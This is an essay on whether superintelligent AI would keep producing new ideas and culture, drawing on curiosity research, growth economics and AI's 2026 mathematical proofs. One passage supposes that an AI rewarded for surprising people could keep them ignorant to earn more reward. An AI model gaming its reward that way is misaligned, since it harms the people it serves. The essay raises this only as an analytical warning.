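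Even a mind that gets bored might not keep inventing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that interest in old pleasures returns with time, so eating strawberries every six months need not become less and less enjoyable. A mind whose boredom faded in this way could rotate through the same ten thousand excellent dinners forever and never invent another. To produce a growing culture, it would need something closer to the taste for learning that Yudkowsky describes. Another reader objected that plenty of people are happy doing the same thing year after year, and would rather replay a racing game than start a new adventure. That is probably true, but a civilization can keep inventing even if most of its members are like this, as long as some of them want new things.

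In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years, and one entire galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once it no longer expected any noticeable improvement, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

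The example is meant to be bleak, but a million years is about two hundred times as long as people have had writing. Roughly speaking, an experiment is worth running while

p × g × N > c,

where p is the chance that it finds an improvement, g the gain each time the improvement is used, N the number of uses still to come and c the cost of the experiment. For a mind that expects to make a trillion cheesecakes, a one-in-a-million chance of a 1% improvement is worth 10,000 of them. So a mind with a long future could go on inventing for an extremely long time without caring about novelty at all. The trouble is what it would invent. It would explore cheesecake, together with any technology that might help with cheesecake, and would have no reason to try writing an opera.

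### Curiosity as a reward

The case on the other side starts from learning. A mind has to investigate the world in order to become intelligent, so perhaps any superintelligence would be curious. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed since the early 1990s that a learning machine should receive an internal reward whenever its predictions improve. In its simplest form,

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning.

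If the machine's error on some pattern falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.2. If the error then falls only to 0.29, the reward is 0.01, and the machine does better to look elsewhere. It gets no reward from television static or from what it already knows. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's version of boredom.

Such a machine would value learning for its own sake, because its reward does not depend on how the learning is used. The orthogonality thesis also allows for this, since a superintelligence that values novelty is as possible as one that values paperclips. Bostrom thinks people might build one deliberately, though he expects a machine that cares only about calculating pi to be easier to build.

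But Schmidhuber's reward is for the machine's own learning progress. A machine that had learned everything it could from human music would get no reward for listening to more of it, or for writing something that was new only to people. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* makes a related argument that an AI that helped people flourish because it found them interesting would eventually know a lot about human flourishing, and its curiosity would turn to something else. Similarly, scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to other experiments once they knew.

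Curiosity might also arise without anyone designing it. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information is so basic to learning that it may have acquired its own value, through evolution or development. If a drive can become an end in itself as an individual develops, the same might happen in a machine during training.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses the best-known precedent, human evolution. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who question their own desires and build institutions for other purposes. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would discard creativity and deep intellectual engagement as inefficient. Much of what people care about therefore exists because their desires diverged from what evolution selected for. An AI's desires could similarly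 diverge from what its training selected for, but they might do so in a different direction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine with 200 strange wants, including an unfamiliar kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that a machine could explore usefully without wanting to explore for its own sake. A person may dig up an odd patch of ground just to see what is there, and find treasure. A machine could notice that this sometimes happens and adopt a policy of digging wherever it takes little effort. If the machine started out with a curiosity drive, it might even replace the drive with a more efficient calculation.

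In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern Branwen argues that play and curiosity help animals cope with their limitations. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it cannot copy an adult cat's brain, whereas robot cats could all start with the same trained network. The robots might also discover a lot without any of them being interested in discovery. Each robot could commit to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the whole population would learn from the result.

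These arguments show that intelligence doesn't require a love of novelty, but they are weaker as forecasts. Most of today's AI models begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and they may absorb human tastes from it as well as facts. Even Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models might come to value a useful strategy for its own sake. Developers also have practical reasons to discourage repetition. Language models have tended to fall into loops, in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, and an agent stuck in a loop isn't useful. So it seems more likely than not that advanced AI systems will have something like boredom. It is much harder to predict whether it will resemble a composer's boredom with the music of the day, because a system can avoid loops without wanting to create anything.

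### Forty runs through a maze

A machine with a single goal might also need novelty more than it seems to. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley got this idea from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked one of 15 similar images and received 15 variations on it. Stanley was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. He doubted he would have got there by trying to make a car. When he traced the ancestry of other good images on the site, nearly all had come from something that looked completely different.

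Stanley and his student Joel Lehman then tested a method called novelty search on simulated wheeled robots in a maze. The robots' control programs evolved through random changes and selection in every generation. One version of the experiment selected the robots that came closest to the exit in a straight line. Novelty search selected the robots whose behaviour was least like any other robot's, regardless of how close they came to the exit. In 40 runs of each version, selecting for closeness produced a robot that solved the maze 3 times, and novelty search did so 39 times. Robots selected for closeness kept driving into walls between them and the exit, while the others wandered into unfamiliar corridors and eventually found their way out.

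Stanley thinks innovation in general works like this. If someone had gone back in time with a laptop and persuaded the people developing vacuum tubes to work on laptops instead, he argues, we would have neither vacuum tubes nor laptops. An agent with a distant goal can't tell which discoveries will lead there, so it may do best to collect many that have no obvious use. This is a good reason to expect even a paperclip maximizer to study some things that seem unrelated to paperclips.

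The novelty search result is a reason to value novelty as a means, though. The researchers judged the method by whether a robot reached the exit, and a paperclip maximizer would judge it by how many paperclips it produced. The result also depends on straight-line distance being a bad guide in a maze. A robot that measured distance along the corridors would have done well by pursuing its goal directly, and one with a map would not have needed to search. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence might replace much trial and error with more efficient thinking.

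How much novelty a goal requires therefore depends partly on how far ahead a superintelligence could see. It would presumably see much further than Stanley's robots, but it would not have a complete map of mathematics, so some undirected searching would probably remain useful for a long time. Novelty search, however, looks for novelty in only one domain at a time, such as ways to move through a maze. Stanley and colleagues later built POET, a program that invents both obstacle courses and two-legged robots to run them, so that problems and solutions would both keep changing. One robot crossed flat ground by dragging its knee until the program moved it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. When it returned to flat ground, it was much faster than before.

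### Asking for something new

Developers mostly want AI systems that do what people ask. If they succeed with a superintelligence, its curiosity may not matter much, because people could request new things whether or not it was interested in them. A civilization could then end up merely efficient because its citizens asked only for things like better trains and medical scans.

There may also be things that people would never think to request. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it. Seven of these humans describe their lives in short memoirs. Conitzer's subject is the control of AI, but the memoirs also raise the question of whether a culture that obeys less capable beings would stay at their level.

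In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so when a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do. In several of the others, the humans learn about disease but can't use what they know, and the colonies collapse. One group is only allowed to give the ants information, but the ants can't understand infection. Another is only allowed to act in ways ants would recognize, so it can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal.

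The sixth memoir comes closest to the efficient civilization. Laboratories full of human scientists cover Mars, and humanity is spreading through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. This produces an immense amount of new science, but the ants live exactly as they always have, because the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it.

In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides to send some of them away at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop more quickly. This is new to the ants, but they didn't ask for it, and Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer.

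The second memoir is a warning about rewards. In it, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony set up anteater farms so they can kill more. A machine rewarded for surprising people could similarly discover that keeping them ignorant earns it more reward, since people who know less are easier to surprise.

Conitzer considers the reply that the gap between a superintelligence and humans may be smaller than the one between humans and ants. A superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He is sceptical, because quantum physics already seems to be near the limit of what people can grasp, and a century of work has not given them much intuition for it. He also allows that people might settle for a future that leaves many opportunities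 unused.

A better reply, at least for culture, is that people can ask for things they can't describe. Someone can ask for a proof of a conjecture without knowing how the proof will go. Patrons have long commissioned music they could not have written, and a person can ask for a story unlike anything she has read. Each new work can also change what people ask for next, since nobody could have asked for more jazz before jazz existed. An obedient machine could therefore take a culture a long way from where it started, in steps that people could appreciate.

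The steps might be too small. Suppose a machine writes thousands of songs and keeps those that listeners like best on first hearing. It would have much the same problem as the robots that were rewarded for getting closer to the exit, because some styles that people come to love sound terrible to them at first. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate a general tension between control and creativity by comparing two societies that want the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which may also produce new weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which probably slows progress. This metaphor provides no evidence about where the best balance lies. But a superintelligence could be both obedient and adventurous if people asked it to spend part of its time on work that nobody had requested,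 and to keep some of the results that nobody liked yet.

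## Whether more intelligence means more ideas

Even if people ask a superintelligence for adventurous work and it willingly does it, how many good ideas it finds will depend on how many remain and how hard they are to reach. Economists have studied this closely because many of them think new ideas are the main reason people keep getting richer. But they built their models to explain incomes, so applying the results to culture requires some care.

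### Ideas and objects

Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for work that rests on a distinction between objects and ideas, which Charles Jones explains in *Paul Romer* (2019). Objects are rival, meaning that if one person burns a gallon of petrol or takes up an hour of a surgeon's time, nobody else can have it. Ideas are nonrival, because any number of people can use the same one at once. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of water, sugar, salt and minerals that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Every child needs a separate dose, but people had to discover the recipe only once. Jones also lists Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as an idea, so the theory covers art as well as technology, though nearly all the evidence for it comes from technology.

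The owner of a computer factory can double output by building a second factory with the same number of workers and machines, without having to invent the computer again. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas it depends on the number of machines per worker. One good idea from one superintelligence could in principle benefit eight billion people. By the same reasoning, a second copy of that superintelligence adds nothing to the stock of ideas unless it thinks of something different.

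### The price of the next idea

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the standard equation for how the stock grows:

Ȧ/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas and Ȧ is the amount added per year, so Ȧ/A is the stock's growth rate. R is research effort, usually the number of researchers adjusted for skill. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate forever.

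Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, concluded that β is well above 0. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades but came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their interpretation, puts the implied fall in research productivity at 7% a year, enough to halve it every decade. Similarly, yields of major US crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the US economy as a whole, Jones finds that a β of about 3 roughly fits the data if λ is 1.

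With those values, research productivity is inversely proportional to the cube of the stock, so once the stock has doubled, each further 1% increase takes eight times as much effort. In the long run the stock is proportional to R^(λ/β), so if a superintelligence permanently multiplied research effort by a thousand, the stock would eventually be about 1,000^(1/3) = 10 times what it would otherwise have been.

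The tenfold gain comes early, though it may seem small for a thousandfold increase in effort. Suppose the stock starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year, and that effort stays constant apart from the one jump. The equation then gives A³ = 1 + 0.06t after t years of ordinary effort and A³ = 1 + 60t after t years of thousandfold effort.

| Years after the jump | Stock with ordinary effort | Stock with thousandfold effort | Ratio |
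|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 3.94 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 8.44 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.94 | 39.1 | 9.9 |

After one year, the civilization with the superintelligence has as large a stock of ideas as the other will have after a thousand years. Diminishing returns would probably matter little to people who lived through that year.

Duplication would reduce the gain, and a thousand copies of one mind might well duplicate more work than a thousand different people. If λ were only 1/2, a thousandfold rise in effort would eventually give about 3.2 times the stock. But people can build more computers, so effort could rise more than a thousandfold. If effort doubled every year and λ were 1, the stock would eventually double every three years.

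### Productivity and patents

Economists infer the growth of A, the stock of ideas in these calculations, from the growth of productivity rather than by counting ideas. Ten times the stock therefore means ten times the productivity, which could come from a handful of ideas or from billions, and a new symphony would hardly affect it.

The choice of measure also greatly changes the answer. For computer chips, Jones estimates a β of about 0.2, because the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold. With that value, a thousandfold rise in effort would eventually multiply the number of transistors by 1,000^5, or a quadrillion. Such an increase is unrealistic, since engineers can't make a transistor smaller than an atom, but the calculation shows that the factor of ten is a poor guide to ideas in general.

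Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to observe ideas more directly by matching US patents to Census records on all private firms with employees. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm increased its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken, but the part of productivity growth that patents did not explain fell. On this reading, researchers are as inventive as ever and something else is slowing economic growth.

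To check whether firms were simply patenting more trivial inventions, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. These also rose relative to research spending. This measure is closer than productivity to what matters for culture, because it is meant to identify work that was new and that others built on. But it covers only inventions that firms chose to patent, and Jones cites research on consumer goods in which at least half of product innovation came from firms that never patent. Changes in patent law also make a patent from 1980 hard to compare with a recent one.

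Another study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), found that research in US manufacturing has become more effective but that its results become obsolete faster. If so, productivity is a particularly bad measure of the stock of ideas. For example, an engineer can still learn from the design of a steam locomotive, though hardly anyone makes money from it now.

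Publication counts would be a worse measure of new ideas. According to AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?*, the number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress was constant or slowing by any available measure. The essay compares producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy is more and better researchers, which AI might provide, but if Fort and colleagues are right, adding researchers might do less for growth. Their view is more encouraging for culture, though, because it implies that a superintelligence could probably find ideas about as easily as people did in the 1970s, even if firms were slow to profit from them.

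### The fishermen and the pond

A cleverer researcher can only find ideas that are there to be found. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* quotes a 2017 working paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote that AI may help the fishermen but wouldn't change what is in the pond. In the equation, a superintelligence would raise R but leave β unchanged.

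Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of two old ones, so each new idea creates more pairs to try. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for a hundred ideas and 499,500 for a thousand. Suppose one pair in a hundred is useful. People who start with a hundred ideas and try every pair get about 50 new ones. If they keep trying all the pairs that each round's new ideas make possible, the next three rounds add about 62, 112 and 300.

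But someone has to test the pairs, and if laboratories can test only 5,000 per round, they will add about 50 ideas each time, no matter how many promising pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones may be what limits growth, because the number of possible ideas grows so fast.

Both pictures could be partly right. The number of combinations can grow without limit while most of them are useless, and Weitzman's arithmetic doesn't show whether the hundredth generation of ideas is as good as the first. In his model, a superintelligence could help by choosing tests better as well as by running more of them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare hypotheses with earlier results on a scale no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. If good choices made one test in ten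 succeed, 5,000 tests would yield 500 ideas rather than 50. Even perfect choices could yield no more than 5,000, unless people accepted the machine's predictions untested.

How many new ideas are left to find may also depend on who is looking. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, suggests that some parts of nature obey "cloud laws", patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for technology to exploit. His main evidence is language. Linguists looked for simple laws of communication for decades without much success, and then language models learned to write fluently anyway. He suggests that plasma physics or economics might be similar. This is a guess, but if it is right, many of the ideas left to find have always been out of human reach. Smith also considers the opposite possibility, that people are already near the limit of what intelligence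 can extract from the available data. In a chaotic system, for example, a tiny error in measuring the present soon ruins any forecast, however intelligent the forecaster.

### Waiting for the experiment

Some tests take a long time no matter how intelligent the researchers are. A trial that measures whether patients survive for ten years takes ten years. If a project needs two years of thinking and eight years of experiments, instant thinking would shorten it from ten years to eight, so a century would have room for twelve such projects in succession instead of ten.

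That calculation assumes that each project has to wait for the one before. If the projects are independent, a superintelligence could design a thousand of them at once, and with enough laboratories they would all finish after eight years. Slow experiments limit how many discoveries can build on one another in a century much more than they limit the total number of discoveries. A civilization might have an enormous number of new medicines while still testing its first new theory of ageing.

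Testing may already be becoming the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. We would expect this from Weitzman's model, because if AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but not easier to test, more of them will go untested for longer. A long backlog can still be useful, since a scientist with forty hypotheses to choose from can do better than one with four, provided she can tell which are worth testing.

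Laboratory work has been slow to benefit from AI, though perhaps not as slow as the title of R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI's value in the wet lab* suggests. The article describes a poll at a life sciences conference in London, in which 54% said that teams working on regulatory submissions were seeing the greatest benefits. Respondents therefore seem to have been choosing where AI helped most, so the other 99% may still think it useful at the bench. The article also mentions a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times more efficient, and laboratories that automate nearly the whole cycle of experiments. Better experimental methods are ideas too, so a superintelligence could also work on easing the bottleneck in laboratory work.

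The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, doubts that intelligence alone would let a superintelligence design many new things. Designers have always had to build things, watch them fail and try again, and he thinks no amount of intelligence could simulate how real materials behave. This seems too strong. He also praises AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out through slow experiments. Even an imperfect simulation can save people from building the worst designs.

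Fukuyama's argument about adoption is better. Everyone knows what a good city water system looks like, but many poor cities don't have one, because residents don't want to pay for it, water workers fear for their jobs and armed gangs profit from selling water. Fukuyama writes that a machine that understood all this would have no way of overcoming it. But a way of getting a water system past its opponents would be a new idea, and arguably a more valuable one than a better pipe. The inventive civilization had new institutions for running cities, and Fukuyama gives no reason to think that people have already found all the good ones.

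### AI researchers in growth models

Economists have also put AI into the equation for ideas. Jones starts by letting machines take over a share α of research tasks. If the number of people grows at a rate n and λ is 1, the stock of ideas eventually grows at

n/(β − α).

As α approaches β, growth speeds up without limit, and at α = β the steady path disappears and the model predicts infinite knowledge within a finite time. With a β of 2/3, this happens once machines do two-thirds of research. With a β of 3, automating research alone can't cause it, because α is a share and can't exceed 1. Automating all research would only raise growth from n/3 to n/2. But if machines also take over the production of goods, the model predicts explosive growth even with a β of 3, because more output pays for more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again.

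Later models tend to be less explosive because they include "weak links", essential tasks that hold back everything else. For example, suppose research consists only of thinking and testing, and that

output = 1/(1/thinking + 1/testing).

If both start at 2, output is 1. Making thinking a thousand times better raises output to 1.998, and infinitely good thinking raises it to 2. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a more general version of this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where both goods and ideas depend on many such tasks. Machines improve faster than people, so each task machines take over starts to improve quickly, but the tasks people still do limit total output. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), one implication is that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%.

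When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume instead that the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links. They also cite recent models by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) and Epoch AI (2025), who highlight the possibility of explosive growth, and by Benjamin Jones (2025), who suggests that bottlenecks could restrain growth even if AI automated research and development.

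*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. The expected timing of automation also matters. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because the author expects automation sooner.

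Most of this is a dispute about how long machines will take to become good at everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, for instance, Jones (2026) says that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, but a superintelligence would by definition be better at that too. If one existed, thinking would no longer be a weak link, though the physical and political weak links would remain. The slow scenarios are therefore better evidence about when a superintelligence might transform the economy than about how many ideas it would have.

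### Can ideas run out?

Without AI, the stock of ideas might stop growing simply because there were too few people to add to it. Birth rates in many countries are below the level that keeps a population stable. If the number of researchers shrinks forever, Jones shows, the stock approaches a ceiling even though plenty of ideas remain. With a β of 3, a λ of 1, initial growth of 2% a year and a research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is

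(1 + 3 × 0.02/0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 1.91

times the starting stock. Humanity would never double what it knew when the decline began. A superintelligence that merely kept research effort constant would remove this ceiling.

There might also be a best possible idea. Jones writes that, in that case, fully automated research would reach maximum productivity in finite time, and the machines would then spread through the universe building more of the same. But this limit applies to productivity, so a society that had found the best way to make everything could still write new poems.

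Whether a field can be finished depends on what its practitioners are looking for. Physicists might finish fundamental physics, because they are looking for the basic laws of nature, and there may be only a few. They could never be quite sure they had finished, since a new measurement might always contradict the theory. A complete list of laws would also leave physicists with most of their work still to do, and chemists and engineers with almost all of theirs, just as someone who learns the rules of chess in an afternoon still has to learn to play well.

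Mathematics has no such list to complete. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, those axioms leave some questions about whole numbers unsettled. That guarantees an endless supply of truths but not of interesting ones, since infinitely many truths are like "7,919 + 1 = 7,920". Better evidence for an endless supply of interesting ones is that solved problems have so far kept leading to new ones that mathematicians care about, and the recent AI proofs have not obviously changed this.

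The number of possible artworks of any fixed size is finite in principle. There are about 10^54 melodies of fifty notes drawn from twelve pitches, and a machine that played a trillion of them every second would need more than 10^34 years to play them all. Listeners would lose interest long before that, because most of the melodies would be dull or nearly identical to others. People can therefore tire of a style while nearly all of its possible works remain unwritten. But artists respond to their own times, and nobody in 1850 could have written a good novel about life with smartphones. As long as people's lives keep changing, artists will have new subjects, even in old forms.

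Kaarel Hänni, in *thinking (ever better) will continue*, argues more generally that thinking has no natural end. How to think well is an infinite problem, because it is always possible to think much better, and building useful technology is another. Hänni finds it profoundly weird to imagine, as people often do, that minds will first work everything out and then enjoy the results, partly because much of what advanced minds enjoy is pursuing intellectual projects and getting better at things. Hänni guesses that the end of thought is more than ten billion years away at the 2024 rate of thinking.

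The argument that problems won't run out is convincing, at least for mathematics and technology. The claim about what minds enjoy is weaker. It fits people well enough, but the superintelligence that wanted only cheesecake would have stopped looking for new recipes while most of mathematics was still unexplored.

Hänni also concedes that intelligence might grow in a burst and then much more slowly for a very long time. The equation behaves this way when β is 3. A thousand years after the thousandfold jump in effort, the stock of ideas is growing by only about 0.03% a year, which an economist would probably call stagnation. But the stock is so large that each year still adds about two-thirds as much as a year of ordinary research did at the start.

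## What AI has added to mathematics and science

Since May 2026, AI has solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is the best place to see what a very capable machine adds to human knowledge, because a computer can check even an enormous proof in about a day, while a new medicine may wait years for a trial.

Every solution to a mathematical problem shows whether a statement is true or false. It may also supply a method that works on other problems, or occasionally a concept that makes new questions possible. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. Methods and concepts matter most to a growing culture because people can use them to produce further ideas.

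The first of the big results came from a new method whose parts were all old. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May an OpenAI model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he conjectured. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Will Sawin of Princeton puts the gain at roughly 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, so doubling the pairs per point would take about 70 doublings. The model used tools that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but the mathematicians involved had thought it far-fetched to apply them to a basic problem in plane geometry. Boden calls this kind of novelty combination. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough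 yet* described the method as "clever" and "elegant".

### What the Navier–Stokes proof established

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Statements C and D are that a flow can break down in those same two settings when a smooth outside force acts on it.

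OpenAI released a proof of C and D, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, on 8 September 2026. Its main theorem is that, for any positive viscosity, some smooth force takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time, and the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded.

OpenAI therefore did not prove that a fluid can break down by itself, and Statement A, which concerns flows without a force, could still have been true. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on that case. They proved that a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed without any force acting on it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, their proof relies on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.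 Neither result has immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, because the equations treat fluids as perfectly continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules.

OpenAI's argument starts from a trick. Any flow at all satisfies the equations if we allow the right outside force, because we can define the force as whatever is left over. The hard part is finding a flow that breaks down while the leftover force stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and gets thinner and relatively longer, like spaghetti. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, then in the core of the vortex

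radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h),

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, which comes to τ^(1/2 − 3h). If we ignore h, cutting the remaining time by a factor of 10,000 makes the core 100 times narrower and the flow 100 times faster. The volume falls by a factor of a million, so the energy falls to a hundredth of what it was. This is how the speed can become infinite while the energy does not.

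Around the edge of the core, however, the leftover force also becomes infinite. The proof fixes this by adding ripples that run in rings around the vortex. The ripples' motion averages to zero around each ring, but they still carry momentum. For example, fluid that moves outward with more spin than average and fluid that moves inward with less both shift spin outward. Two families of ripples, on ever finer scales, supply the momentum that the infinite force would have had to supply. Further corrections leave only a smooth force.

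Much of the strategy came from people. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the idea of building a solution in stages, each adding a small, rapidly varying correction that brings the flow closer to breaking down. They had already produced a breakdown with a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, but their force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, was not smooth. Tao was writing about earlier work by Alpöge and Buckmaster on simpler equations, but according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's result also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention them in its section on previous work.

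So AI supplied the answer and substantially extended a human method. Other mathematicians are already working with that extension. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites specific sections of OpenAI's manuscript and constructs the vortex, and *Part II* (2026) deals with the ripples.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the prime numbers. Some of the zeros are easy to find. Riemann hypothesized that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians care because the zeros limit how irregular the primes can be. If no zero has a real part above σ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly x^σ. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for x = 10^600 is at most about 10^300.

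OpenAI announced on 6 October that a model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in which σ only has to be some fixed number below 1. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) then adapted the argument, replacing one of its main ingredients with a close relative to make the proof shorter and more readable. Ji's value of σ is 599/600. For x = 10^600, that allows an error of about 10^599, which is more than the number of primes up to x, so the bound becomes useful only for much larger numbers. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that the OpenAI proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together.

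On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalized version that Keating considers far more important. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

The outline of the argument is becoming clearer. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The proof connects the primes to elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations, and to theta functions, a kind of infinite sum. It then constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict because a nonzero whole number that is highly divisible must also be large. For example, a whole number divisible by a million must be zero if its size is less than a million.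 Working out the divisibility and size of the objects eventually leads to the critical value of 1/2.

Alpöge chose the overall approach, but Claude supplied some of the crucial steps. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is a quantity in the argument, for a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge has admitted to only limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

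Specialists don't yet agree on how new the proof is. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the earlier OpenAI proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Terence Tao had said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that the problem would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's account suggests a new connection, although not all of it can be new, since Riemann used a theta function in 1859.

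People are already using both the result and the method of the proof. Axiom Math, an AI company, announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of many other number systems. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) uses a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis to show that certain related functions have few zeros with real parts above 3/4. Earlier work without that consequence had reached only 9/10. Hundreds of papers and books had derived results by assuming the hypothesis, and the proof turned all of those results into theorems.

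An answer can also undermine earlier work. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that in October OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly. Hundreds of papers had relied on it. Their reasoning may still be valid, but because it starts from a false assumption, it can no longer establish how fast an algorithm can be. The loss is probably worth it, because computer scientists may now look for faster algorithms they had thought impossible.

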